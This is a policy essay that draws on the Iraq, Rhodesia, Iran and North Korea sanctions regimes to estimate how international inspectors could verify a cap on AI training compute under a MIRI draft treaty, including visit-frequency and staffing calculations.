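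Smugglers could buy a thousand litres of oil in Iraq for $40 and sell it for nearly $160, according to Stars and Stripes (2003). At those prices, ignoring the cost of the boat, smuggling was profitable unless naval patrols stopped more than 75% of cargoes. Late in the embargo, they were stopping a much larger share than that. Smugglers sometimes sent out many small wooden boats at once to overwhelm the patrols, but in the largest attempt the newspaper describes, only two of 80 boats got through.

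But Iraq also exported a lot of oil without using the Gulf, by selling it to neighbouring countries under trade agreements or moving it across land borders. It also made money from the UN's oil-for-food programme, which began in the mid-1990s to relieve shortages caused by the embargo. Iraq could sell oil as long as the buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled, and the UN released the money for food, medicine and other approved goods. But Iraq could choose its buyers and suppliers. It charged some buyers an extra 10 to 50 cents a barrel, paid outside the UN account, and had suppliers inflate their prices and pay back part of the difference.

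Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, led an inquiry into the programme. Its final report, in October 2005, found that about 2,200 of the 4,500 participating companies had paid Saddam's government $1.8 billion in surcharges and kickbacks, as Dawn reported. The inquiry estimated Iraq's total illicit income from 1997 to 2003 at $10.2 billion, according to MEMRI (2005), a media research organisation. So about $8.4 billion came from oil sold outside the programme. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a higher CIA figure for oil smuggling, $10.9 billion, which may cover more years.

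The kickbacks caused the scandal, but they made up less than a fifth of Iraq's illicit income. Much of the rest came from trade with Jordan, Turkey, Egypt and Syria. The coalition could not stop all of this trade, since Turkey hosted the northern patrols and Jordan had let American fighters deploy there in 1996. Iraq's illicit income averaged about $1.6 billion a year, more than the United States was spending on the no-fly zones.

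The kickbacks came to just under 3% of a $64 billion programme, a fairly good result for a trade control. But the same share of the 880,000 chips that BIS approved for China would be about 25,000 chips, enough for a prohibited training run.

### A hundred inspectors at 411 sites

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes from 1991, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions, and it put tags and cameras on equipment that could make either weapons or civilian products. Much of what it achieved depended on staying for years. For example, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons only in 1995, after four years of denials and inspections.

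The inspectors left in December 1998 and could not return for four years. UNSCOM's successor, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), spent nearly three of those years preparing, according to *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (Blix, 2003), a speech by the commission's head, Hans Blix. Iraq let inspectors back in under the threat of invasion, and UNMOVIC began work on 27 November 2002, almost a month before its deadline. By January it had more than 100 inspectors and 58 support staff in Iraq, according to the Sanctions and Security Research Program (2020).

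Over the next 16 weeks, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites and the IAEA carried out 237 at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Together they averaged about 60 inspections a week. In Iran, the IAEA took most of a year to carry out as many inspections as the two teams did in Iraq in seven weeks.

Although UNMOVIC had prepared, it spent part of this period making up for the gap in inspections. Most visits in the first six weeks were meant to familiarise inspectors with the sites and inspection techniques, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*, part of Britain's official investigation of the war. The inspectors also had to check the old tags and cameras.

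The surge still suggests that a modest force can visit many sites. At UNMOVIC's pace of 46 inspections a week, about 100 inspectors could visit each of the 88 Chinese sites estimated earlier every two weeks. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes 29 days at a site with 10,000 chips, so inspectors would visit at least twice during the run. If there were only 18 sites, each with 50,000 chips, they could visit every three days and would come at least once during a six-day run. Keeping 100 inspectors in the field for years would require employing 300, at a rotation factor of 3, plus support staff. The inspectorate would also need a way to recognise a forbidden run during a short visit, and a host that gave it immediate access, as Iraq did while an invasion force was assembling on its borders.

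The inspectors did find violations, including a missile Iraq had built, the Al Samoud 2, that could fly further than the ceasefire allowed. Between 1 and 11 March 2003, UNMOVIC teams oversaw the destruction of 55 of these missiles and 28 warheads, according to the IAEA (2003). But UNMOVIC reported in May that neither the inspections nor Iraq's declarations had shortened the list of older, unresolved questions about what had happened to Iraq's weapons.

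### From a mistaken shot to an invasion

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s patrolling the northern zone mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots did not know that Army helicopters were in the area, even though an American radar aircraft was directing the patrol. Iraq had not violated the zone or done anything else to provoke the attack.

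One such accident in twelve years implies about a 15% chance of another in any two-year period if the risk stays constant, though this is a rough estimate from a single event. Armed patrols carry some risk of a fatal mistake every month, even when the country they patrol complies.

In October 1994 Iraq moved troops towards Kuwait. Within days the United States increased its force in the region to more than 170 aircraft, and Iraq pulled the troops back without a fight. This was probably the most successful use of military pressure in the period. It also enlarged the US commitment, because about 120 aircraft and 5,000 Air Force personnel stayed after the crisis.

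The 1996 strikes followed an Iraqi attack on the northern city of Erbil on 31 August, during a war between two Kurdish factions. Iraq used ground troops, which the no-fly rules did not forbid, but Washington had warned Iraq not to repress the Kurds. On 3 September the United States fired 44 cruise missiles at air defences and command posts in southern Iraq, hundreds of kilometres from Erbil, but this did not return the city to the faction that had lost it.

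After the strikes, Washington proposed a third no-fly zone in the west, but Britain, France and Saudi Arabia refused. The coalition then moved the southern zone's boundary up to the 33rd parallel, close to Baghdad. France would not patrol the added area and stopped flying in the northern zone that December, so the remaining partners had more airspace to patrol with less help.

In late 1997 Iraq began obstructing UNSCOM's inspectors and barring them from presidential palaces. By the autumn of 1998 it had stopped cooperating. The UN withdrew the inspectors in mid-December because the United States and Britain were about to bomb Iraq, which they did for 70 hours in Operation Desert Fox. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back. Several accounts, including those in Air & Space Forces Magazine, wrongly say that Saddam expelled them.

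The strikes may have set back Iraq's missile programmes by one to two years, as the Pentagon claimed. But they were meant to punish Iraq for blocking inspections, and they resulted in four years without inspections. During that time the coalition learned far less about Iraq's weapons than it would have from inspectors who were present but obstructed.

Iraq also became more aggressive towards the patrols. Saddam offered a $14,000 reward to any unit that shot down an aircraft, and Iraq tripled the number of missile batteries in the south. From 1999 to 2001 the coalition recorded about 1,600 provocations across the two zones, roughly three every two days, and responded to 286 of them. By mid-2000, Iraqi state media claimed the bombing had killed 290 civilians.

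At first the coalition promised to hit back hard at any site that fired on its aircraft, but only at that site. Iraq could plan around this rule by firing from mobile guns and then moving them. In January 1999 the Clinton administration let pilots strike any part of the air defence system, at a time of their choosing. This made the response harder to predict, and each exchange of fire could now lead to strikes on more targets.

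By 2002, Iraq had largely stopped flying in the no-fly zones, but it never stopped shooting at the aircraft that patrolled them. Iraqi aircraft violated the zones more than 70 times in the first month after Desert Fox. By mid-2000 they had entered the southern zone more than 150 times, but Iraqi fighters entered the zones only about seven times in the first nine months of 2002. Iraq shot at the patrolling aircraft nearly 500 times that year.

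In June 2002 the coalition began using its responses to Iraqi attacks to clear the way for an invasion as well. Over the next nine months, in an operation called Southern Focus, it dropped 606 bombs on 391 targets, many of them communication links and command posts. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes these preparations approvingly. Officials maintained that every strike answered an Iraqi attack. That may be true, but Iraq still had good reason to see the strikes as preparation for war, and the coalition would have had difficulty convincing it otherwise.

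By March 2003 Iraq was cooperating with inspectors more than it had for years. The inspectors had found some undeclared activities, but not enough to persuade most of the Security Council that force was necessary, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The United States and Britain invaded anyway. The inspectors had left on 18 March, the day before the fighting began, and Blix (2003) told the Council that Iraqi officials helped them leave. The threat of force had already brought the inspectors back to Iraq, and the invasion then removed the government that was supposed to comply.

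### Why Iraq did not rebuild its weapons

After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country for the weapons. In 2004 it reported that there were no stockpiles, apart from a small number of old chemical munitions. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons the same year. The team found no sign that it had restarted chemical production, and no direct evidence of plans for a new biological programme after 1996. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended.

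Iraq took in around $10 billion illicitly but did not rebuild its arsenal, and it is hard to say which measure did the most to prevent it. UNSCOM had destroyed much of the equipment. The United States and Britain held up hundreds of oil-for-food contracts for goods that might have had military uses, so Iraq could not freely buy what a weapons programme needed. The Survey Group stressed that Saddam's main aim was to get the sanctions lifted, which a discovered weapons programme would have made impossible. The patrols probably contributed least, since pilots could not see what a laboratory was making, although they did help maintain the threat of force.

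A developer evading a compute limit might not share Saddam's priorities. Iraq could spend its illicit income on many things that were useless for weapons, but the developer would spend the money on chips. At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, $1.6 billion would buy 40,000 chips.

The coalition did not know that the disarmament had worked. Iraq had destroyed many weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it could not prove that they were gone. Inspectors knew roughly what Iraq had made but could not trace all of it, and American and British officials treated whatever was unaccounted for as a hidden stockpile.

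A register of AI chips could go wrong in the same way, because chips fail and owners throw them out. If 5% of the 880,000 chips approved for China failed each year (an assumption), 44,000 would leave service annually. If the owners scrapped them without witnesses, inspectors could not tell whether the chips had been destroyed or were still working in a hidden data centre, where 44,000 chips could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a week. Inspectors would have to collect dead chips or watch the owners destroy them, starting in the first year of the limit.

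## Embargoes on Rhodesia and North Korea

The warships off Iraq stopped most smugglers late in the embargo, but much of Iraq's illicit oil left by land. Britain had faced the same problem in southern Africa a generation earlier. In November 1965 the white-minority government of Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), a British colony, declared independence to avoid black majority rule. Britain ruled out an invasion and relied on sanctions, including an oil embargo. In January 1966 Prime Minister Harold Wilson predicted that the sanctions might end the rebellion "within a matter of weeks rather than months", but a settlement took until 1979.

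### The Beira Patrol, 1966 to 1975

Rhodesia had no coast, and its oil came in by three routes. A pipeline ran to its refinery at Umtali from the port of Beira in Mozambique, then a Portuguese colony. Trains brought oil through Mozambique from the port of Lourenço Marques or from South Africa, and trucks brought it directly from South Africa. *The Beira Patrol* (Mobley 2002) shows from declassified British documents that the Royal Navy blocked only the pipeline route. Press reports that two tankers were heading for Beira had made that port a public test of the sanctions, even though far more oil was already crossing the land borders.

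The patrol began in March 1966 with an aircraft carrier and two frigates, and three patrol aircraft soon joined them. From late May the carrier was no longer needed, and for the next five years two frigates or destroyers kept watch 20 to 40 miles off the port. The Navy needed six frigates to keep two there, a rotation factor of 3. Assuming 200 sailors on each, the Navy needed 1,200 people to keep 400 on patrol. Seventy-six ships took part in the patrol, and by one estimate it cost £100 million in total, or about £900,000 a month.

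At first the frigates could not use force without permission from the country where a tanker was registered. In April 1966 Greece refused permission for the *Joanna V*, so HMS *Plymouth* could only escort the tanker as it sailed into Beira in front of the world's press. Four days later the UN Security Council passed Resolution 221, which called on Britain to stop such tankers by force if necessary. In December 1967 a frigate fired warning shots at the French tanker *Artois*, which ignored them and sailed on. London then told the frigate that the tanker was not carrying oil for Rhodesia and could enter. In response to the incident, Britain allowed captains, as a last resort, to fire at a ship's bridge or engine room until it stopped. No tanker defied the patrol after that, so no captain had to fire.

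In its first five years the patrol intercepted 47 tankers bound for Beira and let 42 continue, presumably because their oil was for other customers. The other five either didn't stop or left under escort. The patrol may have deterred other ships, so the small number it turned back doesn't show that it was useless. The *Joanna V*'s owner had contracted to deliver 27 cargoes, about a year's supply for Rhodesia.

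The embargo still failed. In September 1966 the British government estimated that 220,000 gallons of oil a day were reaching Rhodesia, which needed only 200,000 under strict rationing. Portugal counted 169 tankers calling at Lourenço Marques between April 1966 and May 1967, 58 of them under the British flag. Many were probably carrying oil for Mozambique or South Africa, but Britain could have regulated its own ships without sending warships.

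Defence Secretary Denis Healey told Parliament in November 1967 that the patrol had been "wholly effective" at cutting the most direct supply route (Hansard, 1967). He cited the closure of the Umtali refinery and the extra money Rhodesia was spending to import refined fuel over long distances. The closure is weak evidence, because the refinery had stopped refining in January 1966, two months before the patrol began. Rhodesia did pay more for fuel, which is the best argument for the patrol, but the extra cost didn't bring the government down.

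### Why Britain kept patrolling

Britain considered widening the blockade to cover both of Mozambique's main oil ports, which would have taken 15 frigates, cost £1.5 million a month, and forced the Navy to abandon most of its other overseas commitments. Oil could still have come through South Africa. Blockading that country's ports as well would have required at least 60 frigates, allowing for rotation, and would have meant a confrontation with South Africa that Britain wanted to avoid. Portugal denied that oil was crossing Mozambique to Rhodesia, and Wilson asked in frustration whether, in that case, it would let Britain station an observer there.

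From 1968 onwards, the Ministry of Defence tried to end the patrol, arguing that it had no training value and that its crews knew oil was arriving by other routes. The Foreign Office wanted to keep it as a sign of Britain's commitment to sanctions. Resolution 221 had no end date, and Britain had drafted it to authorise force only by Britain and only at Beira, so no other navy could easily take over. In 1970 officials refused to cut the patrol from two frigates to one, even temporarily, because an election was coming.

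The patrol shrank anyway as the Navy shrank. Ships spent 717 days on station in 1970, 354 in 1972 and 161 in 1973, so by then there was usually no ship there. Britain ended the patrol in June 1975, when newly independent Mozambique promised not to pass oil to Rhodesia. The patrol had lasted nine years because Britain could afford it and would have been embarrassed to stop it, regardless of how much oil Rhodesia was getting.

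### The American blockade of Iran, 2026

The United States has a much larger navy than Britain had in 1966, and in 2026 it blockaded all of Iran's ports. *US naval blockade of Iran redirects 67 vessels in 4 weeks* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the blockade began on 13 April, five days after a ceasefire in the war that had started in February. The United States lifted the blockade in the summer during peace talks and resumed it on 14 July.

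The operation involved more than 10,000 personnel, over a dozen warships and dozens of aircraft in its first week (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Turns Back Ten Ships as Iran Port Blockade Holds*). *US Navy tightens grip* (Hilotin, 2026) later reported more than 20 warships. Some of these forces also fought in the war or protected tankers from Iranian attack, so the blockade alone might need fewer.

Ships normally deploy for six or seven months, but the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* was away for 321 days, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Abraham Lincoln Pulls into San Diego, Closing 321-Day Deployment* (2026). Its crew went 264 days without a port call, or 208 if a brief stop in Oman counts. Families and members of Congress complained that sailors were overworked and short of basic supplies. A second carrier, the *George H.W. Bush*, left home in March and may stay away for a year, according to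 Cook's *USS George H.W. Bush deployment extended* (2026).

Longer deployments reduce the number of ships a navy needs, at least for a while. If a warship deploys for seven months and then spends 29 months on repairs, training and leave, the rotation factor is 36 / 7 = 5.1. If the same ship deploys for 12 months, the factor falls to 41 / 12 = 3.4, so the navy can keep 50% more ships on station. But the ship comes home in worse condition. Two destroyers based in Japan are due to miss the start of five-month shipyard periods, according to The Vanguard USA's *Diego Garcia port calls strain Navy ship maintenance* (2026), and a retired naval analyst cited in the article expects late repairs on one ship to delay work on others. The main port still open to the fleet is 2,500 miles away, about five days' sailing each way at 20 knots.

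Holliday reports in *Inside the U.S. Military's Open-Ended Mission to Keep Gulf Oil Flowing* that Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution thinks time favours the United States and that it should show it is ready to continue indefinitely. The navy has kept going for months, but whether it can do so for years depends on the repairs it is postponing. Nieberg (2026) reports in *Top Navy officer says troops should expect 'longer deployments' despite 7-month goal* that the navy's top officer has already told crews to expect longer deployments.

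American forces had turned back 130 ships between the July restart and 5 October, according to Seapower's *CENTCOM Maintains Strict Enforcement of U.S. Blockade Against Iran* (2026). By 27 November they had turned back 158, according to Associated Press' *US military says it disabled another ship* (2026), so the rate had fallen from about 11 a week to fewer than four. Shipowners may have given up, or cargo may have moved to other routes. The United States seems worried about other routes, because in November it created a task force to restrict weapons and sanctioned goods crossing Iran's land borders and the Caspian Sea, according to Reuters' *US disables ship trying to leave Iran* (2026).

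This blockade has been far more violent than the Beira Patrol. American forces have disabled at least 15 ships since April, and a strike on one tanker in June killed three Indian sailors. The blockade resumed in July alongside air strikes, which by 25 July had continued for thirteen consecutive nights, according to IANS's *US Redirects 12 Ships in Iran Blockade* (2026). In late November an adviser to Iran's supreme leader vowed to break the blockade. Much of this violence would probably have happened without a blockade, but stopping ships gives the two sides a new occasion to fight every few days.

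### Fuel for North Korea

The Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea since 2006 over its nuclear weapons, and since 2018 these have capped its imports of refined petroleum at 500,000 barrels a year. No navy is blockading the country. One way to evade the cap is a ship-to-ship transfer, in which a foreign tanker meets a North Korean one at sea and pumps its cargo across.

Since 2018, ships and aircraft from countries including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand have helped Japanese and American forces look for these transfers. Many operate from bases in Japan, and contingents usually stay for a few weeks or months. They mostly observe, take photographs and report. Boarding a ship on the high seas requires the consent of its flag state, the same condition that stopped HMS *Plymouth* in 1966.

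The evidence they collect goes to governments and to a Security Council sanctions committee, where any member can block a finding. The South China Morning Post reported that in 2019 China and Russia, North Korea's main petroleum suppliers, stopped the committee from declaring that the country had exceeded its petroleum cap, as they had the previous July. A 2020 UN report found that North Korea had exceeded the cap, according to Arab News' *North Korea flouting nuclear sanctions*.

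The excess has since become very large. South Korea's intelligence service estimates that in 2025 North Korea imported more than seven times its allowance from China and Russia, or at least 3 million barrels too many, according to an opposition lawmaker cited by The Korea Times (2026). The figure comes from one government through one politician, but it fits with other reports. In May 2024 the White House said that Russia was shipping fuel to North Korea from a Russian port at levels above the cap, according to Reuters' *U.S. White House* (2024). Patrols looking for secret transfers in the East China Sea can do little about such direct shipments.

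### Why chips are harder to stop at sea

A barrel of refined fuel and a server with eight H100s each weigh about 130 kg. At an assumed $100 per barrel and the earlier figure of $40,000 per chip, the server is worth 3,200 times as much. A smuggler can therefore afford to send servers by air, or in small lots by any open route. The 5,000 chips that could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 58 days would fill 625 servers weighing about 81 tonnes, which would fit on one large cargo aircraft. By comparison, North Korea's excess fuel in 2025 weighed about 390,000 tonnes.

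Oil also has to keep arriving because people burn it. If Britain had closed every route to Rhodesia in 1970, the shortage would have begun within months, however much oil had already got in. But smuggled chips would keep running for years after every route was closed.

The high price of chips does make each seizure cost smugglers more. A smuggler who sells at k times cost breaks even when patrols catch a share of 1 − 1/k of the goods. For Iraqi oil that share was 75%. If smuggled chips sell for 1.5 times their cost, catching a third would wipe out the profit. This applies only to people who smuggle for profit. A government that wants the chips for a forbidden training run can pay for the ones that are seized.

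Chips are much easier to control at the source than oil was, because TSMC makes most high-end AI chips, while oil came to southern Africa from many producers. A government that controls the first sale doesn't need a frigate to watch one port, and US export controls already work this way. This works only if the government refuses the sales and there is no second supplier. China's own factories could become that supplier, as South Africa did for Rhodesia, since a tenth of their expected 2026 output could be enough for a forbidden run lasting a week or two.

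### How Russia ended the Panel of Experts

From 2009, the Security Council's eight-member Panel of Experts investigated violations of the North Korea sanctions and published its findings. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, and the mandate expired on 30 April (Security Council Report, *August 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026). The next day, the White House accused Russia of breaking the fuel cap.

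Russia could not have lifted the sanctions, because the United States, Britain or France would have vetoed that. But the panel needed a new vote to continue, so any permanent member could end it with a veto. The cap remained in force with no UN experts checking it. Oil deliveries might have grown even if the panel had continued, since Russia was by then receiving North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine and had a strong reason to pay for them.

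In October 2024, 11 countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. The team publishes reports based on its members' own information and public sources. The first, on military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, came out in May 2025, 13 months after the panel ended. A violator with 5,000 H100s could have finished six runs of 10^25 FLOP in that time. The second report, in October 2025, covered hacking and the illicit use of North Korean IT workers.

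The latest report, from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, is *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026). UN rules required countries to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. In its *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*, the team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 are still abroad, nearly all in China and Russia, and that they earned between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The upper estimate of workers is almost three times the lower one, which suggests that outsiders can see little without the host country's help.

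The team has no power to compel anyone. It warned 35 countries before publishing and invited them to respond. Some Council members appear to feel that it lacks the authority of a UN-mandated body. Its reports have some effect because member governments can act on them. The United States, Australia and the EU recently announced new sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers, according to Yonhap's *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But the IAEA estimates that North Korea now has a few dozen nuclear warheads.

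### Mandates for monitoring compute

A body that monitored AI chips could face the same kind of veto. The United States and China, the two countries that a compute limit would most need to bind, both have permanent seats on the Security Council. If the monitors' mandate came up for renewal every year, either government could end it without openly leaving the agreement, perhaps just as its own developers were about to break the limit.

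The snapback mechanism in the Iran nuclear deal avoided this problem for sanctions. A compute treaty could avoid it for monitoring with a mandate that lasts as long as the limit, unless both sides agree to end it. Fixing the method of monitoring as well would be risky. Under Resolution 221, Britain spent nine years watching a single port. It would be safer to fix only the duty to monitor and let the parties change the method, for example by moving inspectors from declared sites to the search for hidden capacity.

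If the host refused to admit inspectors anyway, the other parties might form a coalition like the MSMT. It would have an advantage that the MSMT lacks with oil, because its likely members control much of the chip supply. American companies design most of the leading chips, South Korea makes much of their memory, and a Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them. With Taiwan's cooperation, the coalition could cut off new chips within weeks, but it would still have to guess what the host was doing with the chips it already had.

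## A draft treaty to cap AI training, and the inspectors it would need

If the United States and China both joined an agreement, inspectors could check what the chips were doing instead of guessing from outside. One detailed draft, from the American nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary and precedents. MIRI's researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone if developers built it with current methods. The draft would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

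### What the draft bans

The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would already cover models that are two years old. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because algorithms keep improving, so the same compute produces more capable models.

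The draft limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, because a cap on new runs would not cover them. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download some of these. To keep developers from understating a run by using lower-precision arithmetic, which chips perform faster, the draft would make them report either the operations the chips performed or the equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever was higher.

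The draft treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored site. That is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips in separate buildings would count as one group if they work together or are linked by a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second.

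Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register of their chips. It would then update the register every 90 days. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction. This rule would prevent the kind of confusion Iraq caused when it destroyed weapons without witnesses.

The draft also restricts research that would weaken the caps, such as work on better training methods, training across scattered sites or more efficient chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research, though narrow applications like medical diagnosis would stay legal. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Research would be harder to monitor than data centres, because a few people with ordinary computers can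 develop an algorithm.

### A council of two

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the register, coordinate inspections and adjust the thresholds. Its director-general could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

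A company planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would first show the technical body its code, its training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Training could start only after both had agreed in writing. The technical body could then ask for copies of the partly trained model, and it could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

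The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspicious sites a year in each country, the same number of short-notice visits that the INF Treaty allowed at first. The host would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. But the council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

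Council members could also veto the technical body's decisions, which would undermine one of the draft's best rules. A site must switch off its chips if the technical body cannot verify what they are doing, but a government could veto that judgement about its own site. Barring countries from voting on their own cases would solve the problem in principle, but neither the United States nor China is likely to give up its veto.

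The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up its large clusters or destroy them under supervision. But a country that sent the inspectors home and kept its chips could break the cap within days. Scher and colleagues considered getting rid of the world's AI chips and the factories that make them. Doing so might raise the warning time to a decade or more. They decided to keep the chips so people could go on using existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification, backed by governments willing to enforce it, would be enough.

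They don't expect governments to accept all of this at once. They suggest starting with a joint declaration on responsible AI and having each country track its own chips. The two countries would then set up a secure channel between officials, make yearly confidential disclosures and give advance notice of large training runs. The countries would test inspections together and negotiate binding caps only after these steps. As Bessent described it, the two countries' September 2026 dialogue includes neither disclosures of chips nor notice of training runs.

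MIRI rightly argues that political support for a policy can be missing for years and then appear suddenly, for example after a near miss. But training inspectors would take longer.

### How often inspectors would have to visit

At 40% utilisation, an H100 performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A run of 10^24 FLOP therefore takes about 29,000 chip-days, and a site with n H100s can finish it in

t = 29,000 / n days

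The draft's cap is a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP used in earlier estimates, so a violator needs only a tenth of the time. If inspectors come at random, with an average gap of T days between visits, the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is

P = 1 − e^(−t/T)

| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Chance that random monthly visits catch the run | Average gap needed for a 95% chance |
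| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 5 years | Almost 100% | 20 months |
| 100 | 292 days | Almost 100% | 14 weeks |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 62% | 10 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9% | 1 day |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1% | 2 hours |

Monthly visits would therefore miss almost every violation at a large site. Visits on a fixed schedule, which a violator could plan around, would be even worse. All these figures assume that inspectors recognise a forbidden run when they see one. Scher and colleagues also expect violators to be faster, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, which would cut the time at a site with 10,000 chips to 1.2 days.

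The draft also gives an accused country five days to answer a complaint and then one more day to admit a challenge inspection. If those six days add to the gap between scheduled visits, weekly visits are frequent enough only for sites with fewer than about 2,200 chips, and daily visits only for sites with up to about 4,200. Larger sites need continuous monitoring, which the draft requires.

A missed violation would not necessarily be catastrophic, because Scher and colleagues set the cap below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous. If the danger started at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the cap, a site with 100,000 H100s would need 292 days to reach it, and inspectors visiting monthly would almost certainly catch the run early.

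If the margin is that wide, a treaty could be enforced with far fewer inspectors than continuous monitoring requires. But nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and a violator might start from a powerful existing model. A site with 1,000 H100s could train such a model beyond the 10^23 limit in only three days.

### How many sites, and how many people

Scher and colleagues do not estimate how many inspectors their treaty would need, which depends mostly on the number of sites. In 2023, the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the earlier figure of 16.8 employees per site, covering the larger data centres would take 5,600 to 22,300 people, and covering all those above 0.1 megawatts would take 168,000 to 504,000.

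Those counts include data centres of every kind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), points out that only a small fraction are likely to contain AI chips. A rough model of the AI sites alone needs three assumptions: the world has 30 million H100-equivalents, the largest site has a million of them, and each tenfold drop in size slightly more than triples the number of sites above that size. This is a Pareto distribution, which Scher and colleagues also use to model cluster sizes, but the values here are guesses.

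| Size of site in H100-equivalents | Number of sites | Share of all chips | Employees at 16.8 per site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 10,000 | 270 | 90% | 4,600 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 650 | 7% | 10,900 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 2,060 | 2% | 34,600 |
| 16 to 100 | 4,520 | 0.6% | 75,900 |
| All sites | 7,500 | 100% | 126,000 |

As a check, the model's figure of about 330 AI sites above 10 megawatts is close to the bottom of the 2023 range for all data centres. If the world has twice as many chips, distributed in the same pattern, all the staffing figures double.

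### Moving 3% of the chips

Almost nine-tenths of the inspectors in this model would watch sites with fewer than 1,000 chips, which hold less than 3% of the total. The draft would require the owners of these clusters to move them into larger monitored sites. The owners would keep their chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do, and governments could offer them compensation or cheap electricity.

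Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips hold about 830,000 chips in total. If owners moved all of these into 83 new sites of 10,000 chips each, the total number of sites would fall from 7,500 to about 1,000, and the inspectorate would need about 17,000 people instead of 126,000. Also consolidating the sites with 1,000 to 10,000 chips would leave about 560 sites and reduce the staff to 9,400. Consolidation therefore affects staffing more than almost any assumption about shifts or rotation, as the next table shows.

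| Staffing assumption | Employees per site | 560 sites | 1,000 sites | 7,500 sites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA average worldwide | 1.3 | 700 | 1,300 | 9,800 |
| IAEA in Iran | 7.4 | 4,100 | 7,400 | 56,000 |
| Two posts, rotation factor of 2 | 16.8 | 9,400 | 16,800 | 126,000 |
| Two posts, rotation factor of 3 | 25.2 | 14,100 | 25,200 | 189,000 |
| 30 people on site, as at Votkinsk, rotation factor of 2 | 60 | 33,600 | 60,000 | 450,000 |

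The average of 1.3 people per facility comes from dividing the IAEA's 918 safeguards staff and contractors by the more than 700 nuclear facilities it monitors. The agency also relies on about 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. An AI inspectorate with two posts at each of 1,000 sites would need about 18 times as many people. The IAEA can manage with so few partly because most countries would need months to turn their declared material into a bomb. That staffing level would suit clusters of 100 chips, which need only a few visits a year, better than a site that can break the cap in three days.

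Scher and colleagues also cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations two resident inspectors at each American nuclear power plant. This is a good precedent for putting government inspectors in a private business, but it is a less useful guide to staffing, because two people cannot keep watch around the clock and power companies are not rival states that might be hiding a secret programme.

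Some small clusters could perhaps stay where they are. Inspecting each of the 4,520 smallest four times a year would require about 18,000 visits annually. At the pace of the UN inspectors in Iraq before the 2003 invasion, that would take about 750 people in the field, or 2,300 employees if rotation requires three for each person in the field. Posting people permanently at the same sites would take 75,900.

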